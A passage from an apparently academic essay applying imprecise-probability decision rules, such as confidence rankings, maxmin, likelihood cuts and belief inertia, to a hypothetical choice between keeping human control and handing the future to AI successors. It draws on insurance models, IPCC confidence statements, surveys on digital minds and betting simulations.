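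This corrects one of maxmin's least attractive results, which was to keep human control even when it was worth only 2. It does so without deleting the fringe prior, which still counts whenever there is much to lose. But it leaves the original choice unchanged.

| Choice | Original function | Bolder function | Shorter ranking | Stakes measured from the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover as first described | Human control | Handover | Handover | Human control |
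| Failed successors worth −10 | Human control | Human control | Handover | Human control |
| Human control worth only 5 | Human control | Handover | Handover | Handover |

The 2016 paper also contains a way to reach Handover without changing the function, the ranking or the measure. Hill describes two strategies for someone who has to choose even though the unanimity rule gives her no preference, as happens here on the outermost set. She can rely only on beliefs in which she has enough confidence, like a government that bases its climate policy on full scientific certainties. Or she can also use beliefs in which she has little confidence, like an entrepreneur who follows a gut feeling. With a hunch of 0.8, the second strategy leads her to choose Handover.

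The second strategy would use the narrowest set for the largest decision, which reverses the reasoning that made Hill's governor attractive. It is also meant for people who cannot postpone a choice or stay with the status quo. Humanity can usually do both by keeping control for now, so it has little justification for acting on a hunch.

### The extreme prior is not needed

The sceptic's prior of 0.01 matters less than the three-part function makes it seem. Under Hill's continuity condition, the lower bound falls continuously from 0.8 to 0.01, and Handover loses once the bound drops below 0.6, about a quarter of the way down.

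That quarter is a distance in probability, and it does not mean that a quarter of the available confidence or a quarter of the highest stakes is enough. The ranking only puts the sets in order, and the cautiousness function controls how quickly they widen as the stakes rise. That function could keep the lower bound at 0.65 for almost all decisions and let it fall steeply as the stakes approach their highest level. Even then, the bound would pass 0.6 before reaching 0.01.

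We can therefore state the question without mentioning the fringe prior. Let B be the widest set in the ranking that contains no prior below 0.6. Handover is at least as good as human control if and only if its assigned set is no wider than B. The answer depends on whether the person is confident enough, given the stakes of Handover, that the probability of valuable successors is at least 0.6.

Suppose two people have identical rankings until the lower bound reaches 0.5. The first person's ranking ends there, and the second's continues to 0.01. If each uses their outermost set, Handover is worth 50 to the first and 1 to the second, and both refuse. Deleting every extreme prior from the second ranking would not change the decision. The extreme priors matter only if human control is worth less than 50, because then the first person would hand over and the second might not.

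This also makes the bolder function harder to design. Keeping Handover away from the outermost set is not enough, because a much narrower set with a lower bound of 0.59 has the same effect. The person also cannot hide the problem by grouping sets into a few broad levels. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* permits such grouping only where the differences between the sets do not affect the decision, and the decision about Handover depends on whether the lower bound is 0.61 or 0.59.

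Modest doubts are enough to bring the probability below 0.6, because the probability that the successors are conscious is multiplied by the probability that conscious successors would have good lives and aims. Someone who gives each condition 0.77 ends at about 0.59, yet thinks each would probably be met. It would be strange to call that person a crank, and leaving out their prior would be much harder to justify than leaving out a crank's.

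## Who ranks the priors, and where does the ranking end?

A critic could say that Hill has only moved the difficulty. Someone still has to decide whether the confidence ranking includes the sceptic's prior and, if so, how far out to place it, just as someone using maxmin had to decide whether that prior belonged in the credal set.

Bradley (2024) points out in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* that for every rule that uses a set of priors, including maxmin and the Hurwicz rule, the recommendation depends heavily on the size of the set. Yet decision theorists have paid surprisingly little attention to what should determine that size. They mostly leave open even whether it reflects a person's attitude to ambiguity or how ambiguous her situation is. Bradley thinks this clearly matters to someone who wants to use a rule, though it may not matter to someone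 who only wants to axiomatise one.

Bradley's example is an insurer that covers natural disasters. If it admits every candidate model of a hazard and every variation in the assumptions, the estimates will probably spread so widely that a cautious rule makes its prices too high to do business. It could shrink the set by requiring a minimum reliability, as Gärdenfors and Sahlin do, or by keeping only the models within some distance of the best one. Either way, it must justify the cutoff, which Bradley warns could be ad hoc. The person considering Handover faces the same problem. She hands over if she stops at 0.65 and refuses if she goes on to 0.01, and maxmin itself gives her no reason to stop at either.

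Bradley describes choosing a set as a compromise between robustness and specificity. A small set supports precise claims, such as that the probability of flooding is 0.25. A larger set may support only the claim that the probability is between 0.2 and 0.3, but a decision based on it will have acceptable results over a wider range of possibilities. If a person asks for too little specificity, a unanimity rule may approve no action, and maxmin will approve only very cautious actions. If she asks for too much, she acts on a claim she has little reason to trust.

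A confidence ranking shows this trade-off at every level. An expert who reports only one set has already picked a level, and so has decided for the decision maker how much confidence she needs.

### Dividing the work

The main reply to the critic is that a ranking splits the choice of a set into two parts, which different people should make. On Bradley's view, scientists should determine the ranking, because it depends on evidence, and the decision maker should determine how much confidence to require, because that depends on her aims and values.

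Evidence can make a person more confident without changing the probability she assigns, as with Hill's sampled and unsampled urns. Keynes distinguished the weight of evidence, roughly its amount and quality, from the direction it points. In Bradley's application, an insurer might have the same best estimate for a hurricane contract and an earthquake contract, but much weightier evidence about hurricanes. As the insurer demands more confidence, its sets of probabilities widen faster for earthquakes, so it should charge more for the earthquake contract.

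Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, illustrates the value of separating belief from caution with Ann and Bob, who faced the billion-dollar bet on an unknown urn. We could not tell from the sets they use under maxmin alone whether they differ in belief or in caution, but we can tell from their rankings. If Bob's narrower range also appears in Ann's ranking, and the rest of their rankings match, they have the same beliefs and differ only in caution. If it does not appear there, they disagree about the urn.

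The same test would help a society that received conflicting advice about Handover, because it separates two kinds of disagreement that ordinary maxmin treats alike. Suppose one adviser recommends Handover using priors from 0.65 to 0.95, and another opposes it using priors from 0.01 to 0.99. If their rankings are identical, there is no factual dispute for scientists to resolve, and the public can choose between them by deciding how cautious to be. If the first adviser's ranking includes no priors below 0.65, the two disagree about AI successors and should argue about that.

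An expert who must report a single interval also has to trade accuracy against informativeness, and Hill points out that this trade-off can involve value judgements. An expert who is asked for a ranking instead doesn't have to make that trade-off. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, in *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, divide the work further among three groups in an insurance company. The shareholders' appetite for uncertainty determines the cautiousness function, senior managers choose how to measure stakes, and the science department supplies the probabilities and their nesting.

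Companies can also benefit from differences like Ann and Bob's. Bradley describes an insurer that considers three estimates of its possible losses and would have to hold about $10 million in capital. A reinsurer that is indifferent to ambiguity uses only one of the estimates and would hold $8 million, so both can gain if the reinsurer takes over part of the risk. Humanity can't pass part of the risk of Handover to anyone else, and people who differ as Ann and Bob do would have to settle on one level of caution for everybody.

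### Hurricane models

The best-developed application of the division began in 2016, when scientists at an insurance company asked Roussos and colleagues for help. Insurers buy hurricane predictions from specialist firms because there have been too few past storms to price hurricane cover the way they price car insurance. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, by the same three philosophers, describes how one leading firm, Risk Management Solutions, built a collection of 13 models.

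The firm starts with two models. One uses the record of past hurricanes that reached land to predict future ones, and the other predicts storms in the Atlantic basin and then estimates how many will reach land. Adding sea temperatures in the Indian and Pacific oceans to each makes four. Scientists disagree about why the Atlantic had few hurricanes in the 1970s and 1980s. If a natural cycle was responsible, the quiet period may return, but if volcanic particles cooled the sea, it need not. Adding a version of each of the four models for each hypothesis brings the total to 12, and a simple long-term average is the thirteenth. Some of these models are incompatible with each other.

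The firm averages the models, giving more weight to those that better "predict" past periods from earlier data. But the standard database has only about 300 storms, about a third of them major hurricanes. At most 120 years of records are usable, while the British regulator wants insurers to go bust no more than once in 200 years. Statisticians also have many rules for scoring predictions, and different rules can produce very different weights. Some underwriters distrust the average so much that they inflate it.

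The Fort Lauderdale example uses ten invented model outputs. In it, the insurer that requires medium confidence charges $40 more than it would using the weighted average, while an underwriter who doubles the average probability as a precaution charges $720 more.

The insurer widens its intervals by adding the models in order of score. It first plans to count an interval as high confidence if it covers at least eight models. The modellers object because they designed the eighth model for another region and do not want a decision to depend on it, so the insurer raises the minimum to nine.

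This does not remove the eighth model. Under the pricing formula, the change raises the high-confidence price from $5,860 to $5,910, because the upper limit now comes from the ninth model, which has a worse score and a more alarming estimate. Doubts about one prior can therefore let a more extreme prior set the limit. For the same reason, experts who express reservations about the argument of a sceptic about AI successors may not weaken the sceptic's influence.

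The ranking also ends where it does because *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* assumes, for simplicity, that the ten models represent all the major scientific views. The procedure does not show that they do.

It also offers advice for cases where the insurer can't fully rank the models. If the insurer can identify a best model but can't reliably rank the others, it can add them in order of their distance from the best one. For Handover, this would always put the prior of 0.01 near the edge, because it is so far from 0.8. But a model far from the best estimate could still be well supported. If there is no best model, the insurer might give every model one vote and build intervals around the average.

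In the worst case, even this is unjustified, and the full spread of the models' estimates warrants only low confidence. An insurer that needs high confidence must then use a range wider than that spread, perhaps everything from 0 to 1. Stainforth and others have argued that global climate models are in roughly this position. If views about AI successors are too, then even the range from 0.01 to 0.99 is too narrow for a high-stakes decision, and widening it to run from 0 to 1 reduces handover's lowest expected utility from 1 to 0.

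### The climate panel's levels of confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already publishes something like a ranking. It attaches probabilities to many findings and rates its confidence in those findings on a five-point scale from very low to very high. In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill work out how to use these statements in Hill's model.

Their example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The panel's fifth report gave, with high confidence, a probability of at least 66 per cent that sensitivity is between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, and at most 5 per cent that it is below 1°C. With medium confidence, the report gave a probability of at most 10 per cent that sensitivity is above 6°C. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, quotes a later report that narrows the first range to 2.5°C to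 4°C, again with high confidence.

A reader builds the ranking by starting with every possible probability distribution for climate sensitivity. The medium-confidence set contains the distributions that satisfy all three statements from the fifth report. The high-confidence set is wider because its distributions have to satisfy only the two high-confidence statements. A distribution that gives a 15 per cent probability to warming above 6°C is outside the medium-confidence set but may belong to the high-confidence set.

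The statements only partly determine the ranking. The fifth report's findings on climate sensitivity included none at very high confidence, so the reader can't tell how far the widest set extends. Bradley and colleagues suggest that it might be so wide that its probabilities would look uninformative. Even a large and experienced scientific body may therefore fail to specify a set at the confidence level that a decision like Handover would require.

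Bradley and colleagues recommend that the panel report the same quantity at several levels of confidence. For instance, it could report with medium confidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C is at most 10 per cent, and with high confidence that it is at most 20 per cent. They found no case where the panel had done this. They also want policymakers to indicate at the start which levels they need, because an author who reports only one level may seem to be recommending it, which is partly a value judgement. For Handover, policymakers could ask how confident the experts are that the probability of valuable successors is at least 0.6, since the decision depends on that figure.

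The panel's guidance to its authors, which Hill reproduces, bases confidence on the quality and amount of evidence and on how well it agrees. It also tells authors to describe the evidence and agreement without assigning a level of confidence if a variable is ambiguous, or if the processes behind it are poorly known or impossible to measure. Whether AI successors would have conscious and worthwhile lives seems to meet at least one of these conditions, so a panel on AI succession that adopted the same rules might refuse to supply a ranking.

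### A common scale for confidence

If a panel does supply a ranking, its readers need to know what the panel means by "high confidence". Roussos and colleagues imagine Joe, who follows dance competitions closely, and Roman, who has never seen one. Both put a contestant's chance of winning between 30 and 50 per cent. Joe's estimate deserves high confidence and Roman's deserves only low confidence, but each man might say his own estimate is the one he is most sure of.

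Different panels could misunderstand each other in the same way. Suppose the two panels described earlier both report their lower limits, 0.7 for consciousness and 0.8 for good lives and aims, with high confidence. If "high" means the same to both, their combined minimum of 0.56 for valuable successors also has high confidence. If the second panel's "high" is the first panel's "medium", the combined minimum has only medium confidence.

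Hill proposes a scale for confidence based on an urn with 20 balls, each red or blue. Someone has drawn a ball 2n times, replacing it each time, and exactly half the draws were red. The judgement to assess is that the next ball has a probability of at least 0.4 of being red. As n grows, the balance of the evidence stays the same but its weight increases. An expert can place her confidence in a judgement about AI successors on this scale by finding the n at which she would be equally confident in the judgement about the urn. Two experts who arrive at the same n are equally confident in their judgements. Hill has a web tool for collecting such answers.

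The scale depends on the principle that if a person knows only that one judgement has more weight of evidence behind it than another, she should be more confident in the first. This resembles the principle that someone who knows only the objective chance of an event should adopt it as her probability. Hill leaves open whether weights of evidence from different kinds of scale can always be compared. They could be if weight were the probability that a Bayesian would give the judgement after starting with equal probabilities for everything. For the urn, a Bayesian who started with equal probabilities for the 21 possible compositions would give the judgement a probability of about 0.68 after two draws and 0.996 after 100.

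A common scale would stop experts from misunderstanding each other, but it would not show that their confidence is justified. A philosopher could sincerely match her confidence in machine consciousness to a sample of 100 draws without having comparable evidence.

### Is there anything to rank the views on AI successors?

Hurricane modellers can test their models against past storms. Predictions about whether artificial minds are conscious have no similar track record, because researchers have no agreed way to check them. Researchers do have surveys of opinion and one attempt at a systematic assessment, but neither was designed to produce a confidence ranking for Handover. The uses suggested here therefore go beyond their original purpose.

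In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The median estimate was 90 per cent that digital minds are possible in principle and 73 per cent that someone will eventually create one. Only 12 per cent of participants put the chance of creation below 50 per cent.

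These figures bear on consciousness only indirectly. Someone who gives a low figure for creation isn't necessarily a sceptic about machine consciousness, because she may think that digital minds are possible but that regulation or a catastrophe will stop anyone from making them. But if AI successors would be computer systems, someone who gives digital minds a 90 per cent chance of being possible can't give successors more than a 90 per cent chance of being conscious. She then needs a probability of at least two thirds for good lives and aims before Handover breaks even.

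The survey is much less informative on that second question. Participants reached no consensus on whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall, though they leaned slightly towards positive. Some expected developers to design digital minds for well-being, or the minds to modify themselves for the better. Others expected neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. The participants were also imagining the aftermath of a first digital mind created by 2040, which might be nothing like a civilisation of AI successors.

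A head-count also depends on who is surveyed. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represented people who find digital minds plausible or important. If all 67 answered the question about creation, the 12 per cent who gave it less than an even chance were about eight people. Inviting 33 more people who agreed with those eight would have raised their share to 41 per cent without adding any evidence.

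In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) try to assess the evidence more directly. (Shiller, the lead author, also defended artificial replacement in 2017.) Their model contains 13 stances on consciousness, ranging from developed scientific theories to informal views, such as that consciousness is present in systems that seem like people. On each stance, certain features of a system are relevant, such as attention, self-modelling or similarity to biological organisms. Experts judge whether the system has more observable properties that indicate these features. The 206 indicators include whether the system represents itself and whether it consists of carbon-based molecules. The model uses these judgements to calculate a probability of consciousness on each stance, then averages the probabilities, giving more weight to stances that experts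 consider more plausible.

Shiller and colleagues find that the evidence counts against consciousness in 2024 language models, but not decisively. It counts much more heavily against consciousness in ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, and it favours consciousness strongly in chickens and very strongly in humans. These findings are averages over stances that disagree widely. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises the results as showing that language models get higher probabilities under stances that focus on cognition and much lower ones under biological stances.

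Shiller and colleagues urge particular caution about the probabilities. Their results also concern specific systems, and future AI successors might satisfy many more of the cognitive stances. Greater intelligence would do less to satisfy a stance that treats being made of biological neurons as strong evidence of consciousness, so a sceptic who holds it could keep a probability near 0.01 however capable the successors became.

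One could imitate the hurricane insurer and turn the model into a ranking by starting with the stance that experts find most plausible and adding the others in order, widening the range of probabilities each time. The sceptic's low figure would enter when the biological stances were added. But the insurer ordered its models by how well they fitted past storms, while this order would come from a small pilot study that approached around 30 experts. Ranking the theories by expert opinion is still somewhat better than counting opinions of the conclusion.

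Neither source provides a ranking for the other half of the question, whether successors would have good lives and worthwhile aims. The answer depends partly on a prediction about how they would live and partly on a judgement about which lives and aims are good, and scientists have no special authority over that judgement. Whoever ranks the priors for "successors are valuable" therefore has to make value judgements that Hill would leave to the decision maker, which makes the division of labour harder to maintain. The public could avoid this problem by deciding which kinds of future it considers valuable before it asks experts how likely each kind is.

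### The same sceptic in three places

Suppose a hundred experts each give a probability that AI successors would be valuable. Seventy say 0.8, twenty say 0.7, nine say 0.65 and one says 0.01. A ranking by head-count starts with the most popular view and adds the others in order of support, so 0.01 comes last.

Someone who ranks the views by evidence may disagree. The sceptic could have the only theory that has survived serious testing in humans and animals, while the nine at 0.65 may just be hedging. If an assessor finds the sceptic's case second only to the majority's, the fringe prior enters right after 0.8.

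A third method is to sort views by whether a reasonable person could hold them. The philosopher Jonathan Birch uses the phrase "zone of reasonable disagreement" when discussing such views. In the example, a view counts as inside the zone if its holder can support it with evidence and arguments that informed critics take seriously. This version of the test only separates views inside the zone from those outside, and does not rank the ones inside.

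| Ranking | Order in which the priors enter | Handover's lowest expected utility as the set widens |
|---|---|---|
| By head-count | 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, then 0.01 | 80, 70, 65, 1 |
| By evidence | 0.8, then 0.01, then 0.7, then 0.65 | 80, 1, 1, 1 |
| By reasonableness, if the sceptic passes | All four together | 1 |
| By reasonableness, if the sceptic fails | 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65 together | 65 |

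These differences matter for decisions of moderate size. The person adopts the earlier programme to protect the welfare of AI systems if she uses the third set of the head-count ranking, which stops at 0.65, but rejects it if she uses the third set of the evidence ranking, which already includes 0.01. Experts who agree on every probability in the table could therefore recommend different policies if they rank the priors by different standards.

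If Handover calls for the outermost set, however, the order no longer matters. Ranking by head-count and ranking by evidence put the sceptic in very different places, but both include the sceptic by the end, so Handover is worth 1 either way. Handover wins only if the experts leave the sceptic out. More caution from the decision maker would not change this, since she is already using the widest set the experts have given her. Dividing the work was meant to keep the experts from making her choice, but here they make it by deciding where the ranking ends.

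A head-count will include the sceptic's prior in the ranking unless someone doesn't invite the sceptic or trims the most extreme answers. An assessment of evidence could exclude a view that had no support at all, but the sceptic in the example has a good deal of support. The reasonableness test is better suited to deciding where the ranking ends, and it could be combined with either of the other methods. The test would determine which priors to admit, and the evidence or the head-count would rank them.

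Shiller and colleagues chose their 13 stances to reflect views that are well represented in the scientific literature and the popular imagination, and they included biological stances. This suggests that the theory behind the sceptic's prior of 0.01 should be taken seriously, but a reasonable person might still object to anyone being so sure of it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* recommends that researchers spread their confidence over theories at several levels instead of putting it all on one, and connects this advice with McClelland's case for agnosticism about artificial consciousness. Someone who followed this advice would find 0.01 hard to justify, because she would have to give nearly all her confidence to theories on which digital consciousness is almost impossible.

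Even if 0.01 were excluded on these grounds, Handover could still lose, since any prior below 0.6 can defeat it. Suppose AI successors have a 0.01 probability of being conscious on a biological stance and 0.9 on the others, and good lives and aims have the earlier probability of about 0.89. A person who puts more than about a quarter of her confidence in the biological stance then gives valuable successors a probability below 0.6. She has spread her confidence as recommended, so her prior would presumably pass the reasonableness test, and human control would beat Handover on the outermost set.

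## Can evidence remove an extreme prior?

Someone might accept that the sceptic belongs in today's ranking and still expect evidence to settle the matter. If AI systems kept showing signs of rich and decent lives, the sceptic might change their mind, or everyone else might have good reason to drop the sceptic's prior. Whether either can happen depends partly on how someone updates a set of priors. The literature on updating is mostly about coins, urns and drugs, so Handover is a new application of it, and the evidence in the example is invented.

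The standard rule treats every member of the committee as an ordinary Bayesian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who learns E conditions each prior on E and drops only the priors that gave E a probability of zero. Conditioning multiplies each prior's odds for a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

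Suppose researchers devise a test that AI systems would pass with probability 0.9 if successors like them would be valuable, and 0.09 if not. Everyone on the committee accepts these figures, and the systems pass. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the best estimate rises from 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) to about 0.98 (40 to 1). The fringe prior rises from 0.01 (1 to 99) to only about 0.09 (10 to 99). On the outermost set, Handover's lowest expected utility therefore rises from 1 to 9, still well below the 60 for human control. Raising the fringe prior to the break-even point of 0.6 would take a likelihood ratio of about 149.

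That much evidence is attainable. Three independent tests like this one would have a combined ratio of 1,000, enough to raise the fringe prior to 0.91. The sceptic would then favour Handover too, without anyone being excluded. But tests of systems trained on the same human writing might not be independent.

### Stubborn priors

A prior of exactly 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. A prior of 0.01 can be just as hard to move if its holder sees no connection between the evidence and the question. Suppose the sceptic thinks consciousness depends on biological neurons and that no behaviour bears on whether a machine has it. Behavioural evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 1 for consciousness, so the probability stays the same however many tests the machine passes. The tests might still persuade the sceptic that the systems have good aims, but valuable successors must be conscious too. Only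 evidence against the sceptic's theory, perhaps from research on human and animal brains, could change the sceptic's mind.

Philosophers call it belief inertia when stubborn priors keep a person's range of probabilities fixed however much she learns. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, an example adapted from the philosopher James Joyce. Someone who knows nothing about the coin may admit every prior that her evidence does not exclude, and some of these are extremely stubborn. One such prior might give heads a chance of one in a million and be as hard to shift as if it already rested on a million tosses. After 100 heads in a row, it gives heads a probability of only about 0.0001. However many heads she sees, her set contains a prior stubborn enough to barely change, so her range still extends from 0 to 1.

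Joyce accepts this result for such cases. Vallinder argues that it applies to almost everything a person believes. On Joyce's view, people should have wide sets because precise probabilities go beyond their evidence. But before people have much evidence, hardly any prior conflicts with it, so their first set must contain nearly all priors, and the result applies from the start. Vallinder thinks the way to avoid this is to let people choose their first set largely by personal judgement. That would weaken the case for preferring a set to a single prior, since the objection to a single prior was that choosing it required personal judgement.

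The same argument is a problem for anyone who admits the fringe prior on the grounds that the evidence does not rule it out. The evidence may not rule out 0.001 either, or one in a billion. If she admits every probability above 0, a test with a ratio of 10 does not change her range, because a lower prior always takes the place of the one that moved up. If she stops at 0.01 instead, she must again justify where her set ends.

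Several philosophers have tried to avoid inertia without giving up sets. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, places conditions on the set as a whole instead of on each member separately. Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of sets. The set from 0.01 to 0.99 avoids inertia as long as its members agree about the test, since enough passes will move them all. If the set includes a sceptic who considers the test irrelevant, its lower end can't rise above the sceptic's credence, however many passes there are.

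Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, points out another oddity of inertia, which is that a person's beliefs may depend on whether she first thought of a possibility before or after the evidence came in. Two societies with the same evidence about AI successors might then end up with different credal sets only because one heard of the sceptic's theory earlier.

### Discarding the worst predictors

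Another response is to change the update rule. In *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* (2022), Seamus Bradley shows that a small modification lets people with wide sets learn, though they then satisfy only a weaker standard of coherence. The modification is the likelihood cut, or "alpha cut". Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, define it with a cut-off α between 0 and 1. A prior p stays in the set C only if

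p(E) ≥ α · max over q in C of q(E).

A person finds the prior that gave the evidence the highest probability, discards every prior that gave it less than α times that probability, and conditions the rest on the evidence.

The standard rule already discards priors that gave the evidence a probability of zero, and the cut also discards priors that did nearly as badly. Cattaneo, in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, recommends the cut partly because the usual rules are discontinuous. Under the standard rule, a fringe prior that gave the systems no chance of passing is discarded when they pass, while one that gave them a one-in-a-billion chance stays in the set and counts as much as any other.

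In the example, a person who gives valuable successors a probability of p expects a pass with probability 0.9p + 0.09(1 − p). This is about 0.892 for the enthusiast at 0.99 and 0.098 for the sceptic at 0.01. The sceptic's figure is 11 per cent of the enthusiast's, so any cut-off above 0.11 removes the fringe prior.

| Cut-off | Lowest prior that survives | The same prior after the test | Lowest expected utility of Handover | Maxmin choice |
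|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 | Human control |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 36 | Human control |
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 55 | Human control |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 66 | Handover |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 89 | Handover |

A cut-off of 0.15 removes the fringe prior but keeps a prior of about 0.05, which is low enough to block Handover. Handover wins only if the cut-off exceeds about 0.22.

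The result depends on whether the gaps between the members' priors are filled in, which made no difference under maxmin alone. Suppose the committee has only four members, with priors of 0.75, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.01. If the gaps are left unfilled, a cut-off of 0.15 removes the sceptic, the lowest remaining prior rises to 0.97, and Handover is worth 97. If they are filled first, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's convex sets require, Handover is worth only about 25, and it is blocked by priors that no member holds.

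Enthusiasts also gain some influence, because the cut compares every prior with the best predictor. With an enthusiast at 0.99 in the set, a cut-off of 0.22 is enough for Handover. If the set stops at 0.85, the cut-off has to be 0.25. Someone who wanted to exclude the sceptic could therefore add a more extreme enthusiast to the set, at least if the evidence favoured the enthusiast.

Suppose the stubborn sceptic expected the systems to pass with probability 0.9 whether or not they were conscious, because developers had trained them to behave like people. The sceptic then predicted the result slightly better than the enthusiast did, so no cut-off can remove the fringe prior. The cut removes only priors that predicted the evidence badly, and a person can predict machines' behaviour perfectly while denying that they are conscious.

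Even where the cut can work, someone has to choose the cut-off. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, observe that users must always judge which rule to apply when updating an imprecise model, and that competing rules often lead to incompatible conclusions. Seamus Bradley relates the cut-off to a person's willingness to take epistemic risk, the risk that Gärdenfors and Sahlin saw in dropping a prior that might be correct. But someone who wants to take less of that risk when the stakes are higher will choose a low cut-off for Handover, and if it is below 0.22, the sceptical priors again determine the decision.

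The weaker coherence need not rule out a useful cut-off here. As with Hill's nested sets, she is safe from a sure loss under maxmin if all the sets she might use share a prior. In this case, that means a prior that survives whether the systems pass or fail. With a cut-off of 0.25, the priors from about 0.16 to 0.85 do so. With a cut-off above about 0.56, no prior does, and a trader could guarantee a profit from her.

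### A thousand bets on a coin

A person could also choose an update rule by testing how well its followers would do. Peden and colleagues simulated players who bet on a coin without knowing its bias. In each game, a player sees four new tosses and then bets on heads, bets on tails or abstains. A bet on heads wins 1 − δ or loses δ, and a bet on tails wins δ or loses 1 − δ, where δ is a random price between 0 and 1. Players remember all earlier tosses. Each test lasts 1,000 games, with the coin's probability of heads fixed at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

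The benchmark player, Stan, is a standard Bayesian who starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. The imprecise players start with a set of priors that give heads anything from 0.01 to 0.99, the same range as the outermost set for Handover. One updates by the standard rule and another by a likelihood cut at 0.75. Both bet using a version of the Hurwicz rule that puts three quarters of the weight on the best case, because it had done better than other imprecise rules in earlier tests.

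The cut made no statistically significant difference to profits. Both imprecise players did as well as Stan when the coin was fair or moderately biased, and worse when the bias was 0.1 or 0.9. Peden and colleagues give an example in which the true bias is 0.9, eight of the first nine tosses have landed heads, and the price is 0.7. Stan estimates the probability of heads at about 0.82 and correctly bets on heads. The standard imprecise player's range is still 0.08 to 0.98, and its best case for tails is so attractive that it bets on tails, as does the player with the cut.

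A third kind of player uses calibration, taking its range of probabilities directly from observed frequencies using statistical confidence intervals. This player matched Stan even though it began with the full range from 0 to 1. Its significance level was 0.5, far higher than scientists would normally accept.

These results extend a pattern that Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis call the ambiguity dilemma in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*. They tested imprecise players with nine decision rules, and none beat Stan at any bias. Stan was even better at avoiding net losses, because players who abstained out of caution missed the early winnings that would have covered later losses. A narrower set improves an imprecise player's results but represents the player's initial ignorance less faithfully.

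Peden and colleagues also found problems with how the cut represents ambiguity. It can discard reasonable priors on very little evidence. After a single toss lands heads, a cut-off of 0.75 removes the prior that gives heads a probability of 0.5, and even one that gives it 0.7. Learning can also stall. A player who starts with the full range of probabilities for heads moves to a range of 0.75 to 1 after one head, and still has that range after 200 heads in a row.

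The cut can also lead to a sure loss on a single occasion. After three heads and one tail, the player's range is about 0.74 to 0.98 for heads and 0.72 to 0.96 for tails. If a ticket on either outcome costs 0.6 and pays 1 if that outcome occurs, even a maxmin bettor would buy both, paying 1.2 for a certain return of 1.

The stalled learning and the sure loss depend on how the simulated player applies the cut. It takes the highest probability that any updated prior gives to heads on the next toss, discards every prior that gives less than three quarters of that, and then repeats the procedure separately for tails. If the player had instead compared how well the priors predicted all 200 heads, every surviving prior would now give heads a probability of at least 0.998. The player would also have had a single set of priors for both heads and tails. Each prior's two probabilities add up to 1, so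 a maxmin bettor using that set could not have bought both tickets.

### What carries over to Handover

Profits over 1,000 games are a poor guide to a choice that humanity makes once. Stan profits from boldness because his losses are small, later winnings can make up for them, and every toss shows whether a forecast was good. The players also know that each toss has the same chance of landing heads, so even a few tosses are informative. None of these conditions holds for AI successors. Humanity could not make up for a wrong handover later, and passing a test does not show whether a successor is conscious in the way that a toss shows whether a coin landed heads.

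The players' decision rule also matters. With three quarters of the weight on the best case, Handover scores 0.75 × 99 + 0.25 × 1 = 74.5 on the outermost set before any test. The best imprecise player in these simulations would therefore hand over at once, so a more cautious person cannot learn from its record how to deal with the sceptic.

Calibration cannot draw on frequencies here, because nobody has observed a series of AI civilisations and counted how many were valuable. Without that information, the probability range stays at 0 to 1, so Handover is worth 0 under maxmin.

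The objection about discarding reasonable priors does carry over, since it concerns a single piece of evidence. With a cut-off of 0.75, one passed test removes every prior below about 0.71, including that of a person at 0.7 who correctly thought the systems would probably pass. A cut-off of 0.25 avoids this by removing only people who gave a pass a probability below about 0.22. That is still much harsher than the 5 per cent level used in statistics, which the sceptic's 0.098 would meet.

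### Updating a whole ranking

Peden and colleagues note that their results do not directly imply problems for Hill's approach, which applies a different threshold to each set in a ranking. *Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill 2022) starts from the maxim that new information should lead people to give up beliefs they hold with less confidence before those they hold with more. From each set C, a person keeps the priors that gave the evidence at least probability ρ(C), and conditions them on the evidence. If no prior in C meets the threshold, she drops the set and relies on the wider ones. The threshold ρ never rises as the sets widen, because the same data support weak conclusions more firmly than strong ones, as in the reactor example.

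Hill uses a drug trial to show how the rule deals with complete ignorance. An investor knows nothing about a new drug and admits every prior about its success. After 75 cures in 100 patients, the standard update still leaves her with a range of 0 to 1. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the priors that best predicted the results, which gives her 0.75, and it would also give a single value after only four patients. Hill shows that both answers can belong to one updated ranking, with 0.75 at the lowest level of confidence, the full range at the highest, and intermediate ranges between them. The likelihood cut gives one of these intermediate ranges.

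For moderate stakes, this solves the problem of inertia. But Hill accepts that people may behave "as if there was no learning when the stakes are extremely high". The investor can use what she learned from the trial when she risks a little money, but in her largest decisions she may act as if she had learned nothing. Existing experiments use small or medium bets, so they cannot show whether people update in this way.

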